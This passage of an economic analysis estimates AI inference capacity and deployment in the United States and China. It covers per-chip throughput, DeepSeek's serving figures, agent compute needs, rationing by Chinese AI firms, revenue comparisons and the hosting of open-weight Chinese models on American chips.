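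Larger batches also make each user wait longer. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed each user sees from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The same data centre can thus serve about thirty times as many tokens at the slower speed as at the faster one. Capacity estimates should state the speed per user they assume, but many omit it.

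Caching reduces the computation needed to process input. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If a later request begins with the same text, as happens in every new turn of a conversation, the company can reuse the stored results. DeepSeek found 56 percent of its input tokens already in its cache.

### What this means for the H20

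The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's rated speed, but in measurements it generated 26 to 39 percent as many tokens per second as an H100-class chip. Engineers working with Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, served DeepSeek's R1 on servers with eight H20s each and generated 5,700 tokens per second per server, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). DeepSeek itself got 14,800 from eight H800s. A team using H100s reached 22,300 with shorter prompts, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). These results are less favorable to the H20 than ChinaTalk's assessment that it is arguably the better chip for serving users.

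For serving, each H20 is worth 26 to 39 percent of an H100, which is about twice what its rated speed suggests but still far from parity. The gap likely remains because large batches make writing depend on arithmetic again, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. It should compare best in small batches, where a few users want fast answers. China's 1.5 million H20s would therefore equal roughly 380,000 to 580,000 H100s for serving, compared with 224,000 by rated speed.

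### The formula and DeepSeek's day

The capacity of a stock of chips follows from one multiplication:

tokens per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × 86,400 × utilisation

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and utilisation is the fraction of the day the average chip spends serving users. Dividing the tokens the chips can produce per day by the tokens one user or agent needs per day gives the number of users or agents the chips can serve.

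DeepSeek's figures, which can be checked against one another, cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. They include all requests to V3 and R1 through the company's website, app and paid service for developers.

| What DeepSeek reported | Check |
|---|---|
| An average of 226.75 servers with 8 chips each | 1,814 chips |
| A cost of $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour | 1,814 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 |
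| 608 billion tokens read, at 73,700 per second per server | 95.5 servers reading all day |
| 168 billion tokens written, at 14,800 per second per server | 131.4 servers writing all day |
| Theoretical revenue of $562,027 at R1's prices | $562,100 from the rounded token counts |

The servers needed for reading and writing add up to 226.9, almost exactly the reported average. The figures are therefore arithmetically consistent, but this doesn't prove them true, since DeepSeek may have derived the speeds from the totals. The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says its real revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure because V3 costs less than R1 and the website and app are free.

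The formula should use the average speed across all 1,814 chips, including those busy reading prompts. Together they produce 168 billion tokens a day, or 1,072 tokens per second per chip. A common mistake is to use 1,850 tokens per second, the speed of a chip while it is writing. Applied to the whole fleet, that speed gives 290 billion tokens a day, about 70 percent too many.

At its busiest, the service used 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. The average was 82 percent of that, so:

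2,224 × 1,072 × 86,400 × 0.82 ≈ 168 billion tokens per day

DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when few people were asking questions, so a utilisation of 82 percent does not mean that the other chips sat idle. A company with no other work for its chips would still have to pay for them. The 1,072 is a measured figure that already includes the effect of chips running below their rated speed, so multiplying by a second factor for this would be wrong.

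The number of users served depends heavily on how many tokens each one needs. Someone who gets ten 400-token answers a day uses 4,000 tokens, and at that rate DeepSeek's output would have been enough for 42 million people. But R1 is a reasoning model, so it also spends chip time generating a long chain of reasoning before each answer. If the reasoning makes each response five times as long, the same chips can serve 8.4 million people.

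Either number is large for 1,814 chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies is more than 1,500 times the compute of those chips. With early-2025 models, simple chat for China's entire population would have used a few percent of that estimated total.

### The same calculation in 2026

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. In June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt for the model on Nvidia's B200, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. Each chip uses about 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so a megawatt powers 461 chips, and each produces about 1,085 tokens per second.

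That is almost the same number of tokens per chip as DeepSeek got from an older chip sixteen months earlier. The better hardware has instead been used to run a bigger model and to give each user tokens more than twice as fast as the 20 to 22 per second that DeepSeek's customers had.

With 100,000 B200s, a large cluster by 2026 standards, and 80 percent utilisation:

100,000 × 1,085 × 86,400 × 0.8 ≈ 7.5 trillion tokens per day

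At 4,000 tokens each, that would serve 1.9 billion light chat users. However, the per-megawatt figure of 1,085 does not separate tokens written from tokens read. The same article's cost figures assume prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. If the per-megawatt figure includes prompts in that proportion, only a ninth of it is output, and the cluster would serve about 210 million people.

Confusing tokens processed with tokens written causes a larger error for agents, because their requests consist almost entirely of existing text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested V4 Pro on coding-agent traffic in which the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. A company with similar traffic can therefore report a number about 200 times larger if it counts all the tokens its systems process instead of only those they write.

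Throughput figures also go out of date quickly. The B200 produced only 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the day V4 Pro came out, and six weeks of software work produced the entire increase. AMD's MI355X improved more than a hundredfold in a month. On the first day it produced only one or two tokens per second per user, because engineers had not yet written efficient code for that model on that chip. Fewer outside programmers work on Huawei's chips than on AMD's, so the rated speed of Huawei's chips is probably a worse guide to what they can serve, at least in the weeks after a new model appears.

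### When the user is an agent

An agent works through a task in many steps, and each step is a new request that contains everything the agent has done so far. It may read files, run a program, look at the result and continue for hours. With the cache, the model doesn't have to process the whole history again at every step. But the cache takes up memory on the chip, so memory also becomes a limit.

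Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions on servers with eight chips. They ran 196 sessions at once on B200s and 384 on B300s, which have 50 percent more memory. The model's parameters take up the same amount of memory on either chip, so the extra memory nearly doubled the room for caches, from 22 million to 43 million tokens. These were test settings, and a company might run more or fewer sessions depending on how much delay its customers accept.

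Dividing 196 by eight gives about 25 agents per B200. The cluster of 100,000 chips, again at 80 percent utilisation, could run about 2 million agents around the clock. It could instead serve between 210 million and 1.9 billion light chat users, so one agent uses as much capacity as between 100 and 1,000 of these users.

Many people will also run more than one agent. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 50 chips for a day, but list prices are certainly higher than chip costs. DeepSeek's were about 6.5 times its chip costs, and if OpenAI's margin is similar, its median researcher uses about eight chips.

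At eight chips per person, the 1,814 chips that served all of DeepSeek's users in February 2025 would support only about 230 people working this way. All the AI compute in the world in mid-2026, about 44 million H100-equivalents, would support fewer than 6 million. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case, since they work on AI and presumably don't pay list prices. Chat needs so little compute that a country with an eighth of its rival's stock can offer it to everyone. But if a large part of the workforce comes to rely on teams of agents, as Heim's "virtual employees" imply, the size of the stock matters much more.

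### What research and training leave for users

These calculations cannot use a country's whole stock of chips, because much of it does other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then in operation. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five best-equipped developers, which also include the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI describes all of these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

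Much of the rest is not used for chatbots or agents. Meta uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for Instagram, and outsiders estimate that this work took around half of its AI compute in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies paying for Gemini. Smaller developers, open-weight models and image generators use some of what remains. ByteDance also runs video feeds, so a similar share of China's compute presumably goes to work other than chatbots and agents.

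Serving customers competes with research for an AI company's chips, and no leading company publishes how it divides them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose this and have outside auditors check it. In their example disclosure, serving customers takes 19 percent of compute, research to make models more capable takes 64 percent, safety research and checks for misuse take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. These numbers are illustrative, but both writers follow the industry closely and presumably chose values they find plausible.

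If OpenAI had split its compute that way at the end of 2025, only about 320,000 of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents would have been serving customers. Larsen and Dean also show the same company after it cuts capabilities research to about a fifth of its compute. Serving customers then gets 51 percent of the compute, 2.7 times as much as before, without any new chips. A government or company could greatly increase deployment this way.

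Most research compute goes into doing experiments, generating training data and running agents that help the researchers, rather than into the final training run of a new model.

### Does a lead of 9 to 1 become 17 to 1?

If the United States and China use the same fraction of their compute for research, the ratio of their deployment compute is the same as the ratio of their total compute. In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Avi Parrack argues that the American lead in deployment could be much larger. Parrack starts from a lead of 9 to 1 and supposes that China uses half its compute for research.

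Suppose China has 1 unit of computing capacity and the United States has 9. If each uses 0.5 units for research, China has 0.5 left for users and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

This is correct if the United States conducts one research effort the size of China's. But American companies compete and keep their results secret, so each has to make many of the same discoveries itself. Parrack writes that "each US frontier lab" could match China's research effort. If five of them do, they use 2.5 units in total, which leaves 6.5 for users and reduces the lead in deployment to 13 to 1.

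Parrack adds that each laboratory could do this with a small fraction of its own compute, but Epoch AI's estimates don't support that. If other countries hold 18 percent of the world's compute, as customs data suggest, then 1 unit is about 8 percent of the world total. Half a unit is about 4 percent, or some 660,000 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. That was nearly two-fifths of OpenAI's compute at the time and roughly all of xAI's. The laboratories' compute has grown since then, but so has China's.

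The general formula, with China's total set to 1, is:

deployment ratio = (US lead − US research) ÷ (1 − Chinese research)

The table applies it to Parrack's starting figure and to the working range of six to eight from the previous section. Every case assumes that China spends half its compute on research.

| US lead in total compute | US matches China's research once | Five US labs each match it | US also spends half | US spends two-thirds |
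|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 9 to 1 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 6 |

The last column matters because Parrack calls nine times "something of a floor", which holds only if the United States spends no larger a share of its compute on research than China does. American laboratories are competing to build more capable models, and a research share of two-thirds would be consistent with Larsen and Dean's example. But that example covers one laboratory, and much US compute belongs to companies that do no frontier research.

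Parrack's essay argues for slowing frontier research in the United States, and the 17 to 1 ratio is best read as part of that argument. It shows what the country could deploy if it held its research compute to China's level and used the rest to serve users. It does not describe how American companies divide their compute today. The assumption that China spends half its compute on research is a guess. If the share were only a fifth, a 9 to 1 lead in total compute would become an 11 to 1 lead in deployment with one American research effort the size of China's, and 10 to 1 with five.

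All of these ratios assume that the two countries run models of equal size and capability. A larger model needs more operations and memory for each token, so the country with larger models gets fewer tokens from the same chips. It may still get as much work done, because a larger model that solves a problem on the first attempt can use less compute than a smaller one that needs five attempts.

They also assume that both countries get the same service from a unit of compute. This is probably close to true on identical chips. DeepSeek published its methods, and within about ten weeks the team behind SGLang, a free program for serving models, matched its performance on American-owned hardware. Chinese developers have had more reason than most to use compute efficiently. Chan told Congress that they had resorted to engineering solutions because they could not get the chips or capital that their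 American rivals had.

The chips are not identical, though, and for agents the difference is large. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, tests how many agents a system can run while keeping each one above a fixed speed. At the slowest setting, 20 tokens per second, Nvidia's GB300 racks ran 61,354 agents per megawatt and the H200, the best chip that Nvidia may sell to China, ran 2,594, according to Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*. (The benchmark counts only the power that the chips themselves draw, so a real data centre would run fewer agents per megawatt on either.)

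Part of that 24-to-1 gap may be due to software. Quilici and colleagues note that Nvidia and the maintainers of vLLM, another free serving program, have not focused on tuning Kimi K3, an even larger Chinese model, for the H200's generation of chips. A Chinese company with tens of thousands of H200s would have a strong reason to do that tuning itself. But the H200 also has too little memory to hold many agents' caches, and software cannot fully make up for that. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents, which treats an H200 as equal to an H100, therefore probably understates the American lead in running agents, except where Chinese companies rent the newest chips abroad.

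Finally, the ratios hold only if there is enough demand to use all the chips. To provide seventeen times as much service with 8.5 units of capacity against China's 0.5, American companies would have to find customers for all of it, at home or abroad, at prices that cover the cost. If they could sell only 3 units, the ratio of service would be 6 to 1, and the remaining chips would go back to research or sit idle.

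## How to tell whether a shortage of compute is limiting deployment

Compute limits a company's deployment if the company could immediately sell the output of one more chip for more than the chip costs to buy and run. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so they have to look for signs of it.

| Observation | Suggests a shortage of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Closed sign-ups and usage caps | Compute | The service may be free, or priced far below its cost |
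| Price rises | Compute | The company may simply want better margins |
| Delayed releases | Compute | Companies rarely give the real reason for a delay |
| Research loses chips to customers | Compute | Managers may prefer revenue now |
| Idle chips | Customers or good software | The chips may be unable to run the models people want |
| Price cuts | Customers | Serving may have become cheaper |
| Falling investment | Money or customers | The company may be unable to buy chips |

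Rationing is weak evidence of a compute shortage unless the price is also known. Suppose a company has enough chips for a million subscribers, and 1.5 million people want to subscribe at $10 a month. It can turn half a million of them away, or it can charge $20, at which only a million still want the service. The higher price removes the queue without adding any chips, so a company with no waiting list may still be short of compute. A long waiting list for a free service also doesn't prove that many people would pay what it costs to serve them.

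### Rationing in China

Almost all the signs of a compute shortage appeared in China in 2026. In January Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers already took the vast majority of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models. ChinaTalk published a translation of his remarks in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

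Part of this shortage was Alibaba's own choice. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that after Lin left, employees asked why outside customers could easily buy compute from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own teams didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren, answering for the company, attributed this to "several historical factors". A simpler explanation is that Alibaba earns money from the compute it sells to outside customers.

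By April the customers were going short too. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes developers and cloud companies throttling services, rationing access and raising prices:

- Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, cut sales of its coding subscription in January to 20 percent of their earlier level. It raised prices in February and March and gave refunds in April.
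- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package, and the premium one often sold out.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips.
- Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users.

These company details come from an AI-generated digest of the article, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

In July Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026) reports that Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all paused or limited new subscriptions at some point between April and July. A surge in demand after a popular launch could explain a week's shortage at any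 company, but not four months of these restrictions.

DeepSeek is a less clear case. In November 2026 it reduced the maximum input length and set daily limits, which some users reached after less than two hours of use. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* quotes a user who would gladly have paid to continue, but DeepSeek had no paid plan for its app. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its compute for training. It could serve many more people with the chips it already has if it trained less, so the limits result from its choice to use so much compute for training as well as from a shortage of chips.

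Capital spending is evidence that doesn't depend on what companies tell their customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba, which makes its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, did not have the same difficulty. A company short of customers would also cut its spending, but a chip shortage better fits Rhodium's forecast that spending on AI infrastructure by 13 Chinese companies will double to $139 billion in 2026 as more chips become available.

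Money also limits Chinese companies, though probably only after chips do. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Rhodium puts Chinese AI investment at only 15 to 20 percent of the American level, and attributes the gap to financing as well as chips. Electricity doesn't seem to be a problem. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the Beijing conference that China was strong in power and infrastructure and that the bottlenecks were chip production and software.

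### Price cuts and idle data centres

Prices rose early in 2026, but some then fell. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent in late May, and Tencent Cloud halved its charges for a model by the Shanghai company MiniMax in June, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026). By August developers were raising prices again, according to *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026).

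Price cuts like these would normally suggest that sellers have too few customers, but DeepSeek's cut looks more like the result of lower costs than a price war. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek keeps 70 to 80 percent of what developers pay for its V4 models after the cost of serving them, which makes the price more than three times the cost. That is hard to reconcile with an unnamed insider's claim to Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone, since electricity is only part of the cost. (The insider may have meant cached input, which DeepSeek sells for almost nothing.) Companies short of compute may also cut prices to win customers they hope to serve later. *The AI token takeover in China* (Business Times, 2026) describes Chinese companies as torn between the two policies.

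The reports of idle data centres are harder to dismiss. In early 2025, when DeepSeek's chief executive was repeatedly complaining of a shortage, ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* set out to explain how China could have too much compute and too little at once. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* describes how a rush into renting out compute faded during 2025, and how hardly anyone bought servers with a model already installed. Some of the earlier boom existed only in company accounts. In one scheme, several cloud companies split a project, and a company that did 20 percent of the work booked all of the revenue to lift its share price.

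A chip can stand idle during a shortage because it doesn't suit the work. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs 35 of them, closely connected, to hold a single copy. DeepSeek spread its much smaller V3 over 144 chips to serve it efficiently. A provincial data centre with a few hundred chips of three different makes can't serve a model this way, even if their total rated speed is high.

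Software makes the problem worse because a Chinese developer who wants to use idle Huawei chips must first adapt each new model to them. Yao named the software ecosystem as one of China's two main bottlenecks. The chips' location probably matters less for chatbots and agents, because sending text across the country takes a few hundredths of a second, while writing an answer takes many seconds. It matters more for work such as choosing the next video to show, where any delay is noticeable.

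The date of the evidence also matters a good deal. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that demand for AI compute in China grew 417 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew 128 percent, Caixin reports. If supply had equaled demand a year earlier, it would have covered 44 percent of demand in early 2026 (2.28 ÷ 5.17). If supply had been twice demand in early 2025, which would fit the reports of idle chips, it would have covered 88 percent a year later. The growth rates are therefore compatible with a severe shortage or a mild one, and unmet demand is itself difficult to measure.

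### American companies ration too

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly what ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese companies combined. Anthropic still had to limit use in April 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers run outside tools, such as the popular agent program OpenClaw, on flat-rate plans. The tools used so many tokens that the plans lost money, according to the digest of Caixin's April article, which also describes a worldwide shortage of advanced chip production at TSMC.

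American cloud companies are spending as if they could sell far more computing than they can supply. By Rhodium's figures, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had $191 billion of free cash flow in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026, because they were spending so much on data centres, and they raised $163 billion of debt in that half-year. Some of this spending is a bet on future demand, but much of the demand already exists. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

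Usage limits show that people want more AI than companies can supply at the price they charge. In 2026 that was true of companies with very different amounts of compute, so usage limits alone can't show that a country has little compute. One reason for the limits is that the average exchange uses more tokens than it used to. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told The Business Times that an exchange with an early chatbot took a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models raised that to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000. If a company's capacity doubled while its average exchange grew fivefold, it would have to turn away customers it used to serve, unless caching or better software made up the difference.

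This supports the second statement in the popular claim, that compute limits how much AI a country can deploy. In both countries, paying customers would probably use the capacity of an extra chip of the right kind. But the output of the two countries' AI industries is better evidence than their waiting lists for how large the American advantage in deployment is.

### Counting tokens

ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to The Business Times. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that the company was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 42 trillion a day.

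The two figures are eight months apart, which matters because the market is growing fast. Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models, grew seven- to eightfold in the year to April 2026. If Google's volume grew at that rate, it would have reached about 160 trillion tokens a day by June, close to Doubao's. This estimate is rough because OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the market, but it gives no reason to think that ByteDance processes several times as many tokens as Google.

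Even token counts from the same day would be difficult to compare, because they can cover different kinds of use. Doubao had about 380 million monthly users, so 180 trillion tokens a day would be over 470,000 per user. Someone who gets ten short answers a day uses about 4,000, so most of the volume must come from business customers, agents and ByteDance's own products.

The models must also be much smaller than the leading ones, or most of the text must come from a cache. The formula for inference capacity gives about 7.5 trillion tokens a day for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s running DeepSeek's V4 Pro. At that rate, Doubao would need 2.4 million B200s, which would have nearly twice the processing power that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. ByteDance has only part of the Chinese total.

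Token counts also depend on the mix of input and output, since agents read far more than they write. Free use adds tokens that users might not have paid for. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash led OpenRouter's worldwide ranking in mid-November with 59.2 trillion tokens in a week, according to Yicai Global. That is about 8.5 trillion a day for one model on one marketplace, but developers also use cheap models for work they would not give to an expensive one. Token counts are useful for tracking one company's growth over time, but they are nearly useless for comparing how much AI two countries deploy unless the companies also publish which models they run and how much of the text is new output.

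### What Chinese AI companies earn

Revenue has the advantage of counting only services that someone thought were worth paying for. In October 2026 Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to its *Geopolitics of AI* page. The comparison uses annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* gives the figures for September 2026.

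| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI | about $40 billion |
| ByteDance | about $4 billion |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | about $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese figures add up to $11 billion, compared with $105 billion. Rhodium Group reached nearly the same total, $10.7 billion for seven companies, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). This only weakly confirms the first count, because Rhodium has the same figures as that count for the two largest companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, and probably took them from the same source.

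Those two numbers mostly cover sales of model access through the companies' clouds. Alibaba reported $1.82 billion of revenue from AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, or $7.3 billion a year, three times its figure in the table. Using the broader number would raise the Chinese total to about $16 billion and the ratio to 15 percent.

ByteDance also earns money from AI indirectly. Studios use its video model to make short dramas cheaply, then advertise them on Douyin, its Chinese video app. Zhang cites an industry insider who put spending on these ads at 120 million yuan (about $18 million) a day at its peak. A full year at that rate would bring in more than the $4 billion in the table.

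The American side is incomplete too, because it leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta earn far more from advertising, much of it supported by AI, than ByteDance does from short dramas. The 10 percent is therefore a ratio between two groups of companies, and the ratio between the two countries could be higher or lower.

### Why the revenue gap is wider than the compute gap

OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly ten times as much as the six Chinese companies but, by rough estimates, have only two to three times as much compute, so they earn between three and five times as much per unit of compute. The estimate of twice as much compute assumes that the six had half of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The higher estimate uses Pilz and Khan's ratio of 10 to 1 between the top five developers in each country. If the American five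 had half of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, the Chinese five had about a million, and OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly three times that. The comparison uses compute from the end of 2025 but revenue from the following September.

Lower prices explain part of this. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20 a month, while Zhipu's chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan (about $12) and MiniMax's video-generation plans start at 55 yuan (about $8). Prices for developers are also low. Zhipu announced a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). ByteDance's $4 billion a year, spread over Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day, comes to about six cents per million tokens.

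Chinese developers find it hard to charge more because most of their models are open-weight, and other companies, many of them abroad, can offer the same models for less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. For DeepSeek at least, revenue is a very poor measure of how much people use its models.

The usual explanation is that Chinese customers won't pay for software. Yao said at the Beijing conference that American businesses were more willing to pay, and that this is why many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. Developers interviewed in *The realities of AI start-ups in 2025* said launching a product in China was a way to lose money. Kuaishou earned over 70 percent of the revenue from its video generator, Kling, overseas.

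The data on paying users support this less than one might expect. About 6 percent of the people using MiniMax's apps in 2025 paid for them, compared with about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users. But *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad, so its figures are weak evidence about consumers in China. They do suggest that AI apps everywhere normally give most of their service away. OpenAI, for example, spent $3.9 billion a year answering free users' queries.

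Access to foreign markets varies just as much between companies. Zhipu earned only 9.8 percent of its 2025 revenue abroad. Fortune reports that 6.1 percent of US businesses that spend money on AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. Some of that money goes to the platforms rather than the model developers.

Price, however, depends partly on compute. Customers pay more for better and faster models, and better models come partly from research that needs chips. Shen notes that users found Kimi K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models, and a company with spare chips could have sped it up by running it in smaller batches. Restricted access to the best chips also raises the cost of each token, and *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026) reports that this restriction is the heaviest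 cost burden on Chinese data centres. Some of the three- to fivefold difference in revenue per unit of compute is therefore an indirect effect of having fewer and worse chips.

Zhipu is the best evidence that chips were holding back revenue directly. By Rhodium's figures, its annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, even though it was turning subscribers away for part of that time. Its customers were evidently willing to pay, and more chips would have let it serve more of them. But even if enough chips to match OpenAI and Anthropic tripled the revenue of all six Chinese companies at current prices, they would together earn $33 billion a year, less than a third of what the two American companies earn.

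## How to account for Chinese models that run on American chips

Moonshot ran short of chips within days of launching Kimi K3 in July 2026. By 27 July it had published the model's weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so any business with enough chips could sell access to K3. China's compute still limited how many people Moonshot could serve, but it did not limit total use of K3, as it would have if the model had been closed.

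Whoever hosts an open-weight model supplies the chips for each request. A small model can run on the user's own laptop, but K3 is far larger. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter, so about 20 H100s could hold a copy, compared with 35 at one byte per parameter. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines and most to reach it through an inference provider or a cloud company. NVIDIA also offers it as a trial service on its own platform.

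### Who earns what from one request

Suppose a software developer in Nairobi uses an agent that runs on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

1. The agent sends a request to OpenRouter, the American marketplace for models. OpenRouter takes a cut of roughly 5 percent, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, and forwards the request to an inference provider.
2. The provider, perhaps the American company Fireworks, runs the request through its copy of the model and returns the answer. It receives the rest of the price.
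3. Out of that money the provider pays for chips, which it may rent from an American cloud company. The cloud company has already paid Nvidia for them.
4. DeepSeek gets nothing, because its licence lets anyone sell access to the model without paying. It earns money only when a request goes to its own servers.

Each request to DeepSeek's model on OpenRouter brings in very little money. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agent request on the platform in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens. Using the same data, 爱范儿's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026) reports that customers paid about $0.02 per million tokens for the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and $0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A thousand average requests would therefore cost the developer $1.72 with DeepSeek's model and $51 with Claude. Of the $1.72, OpenRouter would keep about 9 cents and the provider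 would receive $1.63.

Moonshot wants a share of what its hosts earn. The K3 licence requires businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold comically low because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The July 2025 licence for the earlier K2 model required only credit. Under the clause, which Willison quotes, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2".

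In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The talks were at an early stage. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot already had similar agreements with smaller cloud companies.

The table divides $100 of customer spending on OpenRouter, assuming that an outside company hosts the model and that Moonshot gets the full 30 percent.

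| Who receives it | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | $5 | $5 |
| Host, before it pays for chips and power | $95 | $66.50 |
| Chinese developer | $0 | $28.50 |

### Success in chips, trouble for models

In November 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Sam Bresnick argued in Fortune that running Chinese models on American chips defeats part of America's AI strategy. The Trump administration wants the United States to lead in chips, cloud services and models, and it promotes exports of American chips. These chips are filling data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The data centres' owners rent capacity to inference providers, which serve whatever models their customers want, and many customers want Chinese ones.

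China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas, so Chinese models would reach far fewer people abroad without American hardware. The three conclude that America's success in chips and cloud services is undermining its success in models. They count at least 16 inference providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. They also cite Moonshot's terms for large hosts as a way for Chinese developers to earn money from American infrastructure.

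Hosting outside China also helps because a company that would never send its code to a server in Beijing can use a Chinese model on a server in Virginia. Customers do pay for privacy, and 爱范儿 reports that accounts requiring providers to keep none of their data made up 22 percent of spending on OpenRouter in 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

But the argument puts too much of the blame on chips. A data centre full of Nvidia hardware can run American models just as well, so exporting the hardware doesn't by itself favour either country's models. The Chinese models' advantage is their lower price. In July, Fortune (2026) put the cost of a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for K3, $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Chip exports help Chinese models most where customers can't afford the American ones.

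### What downloads measure

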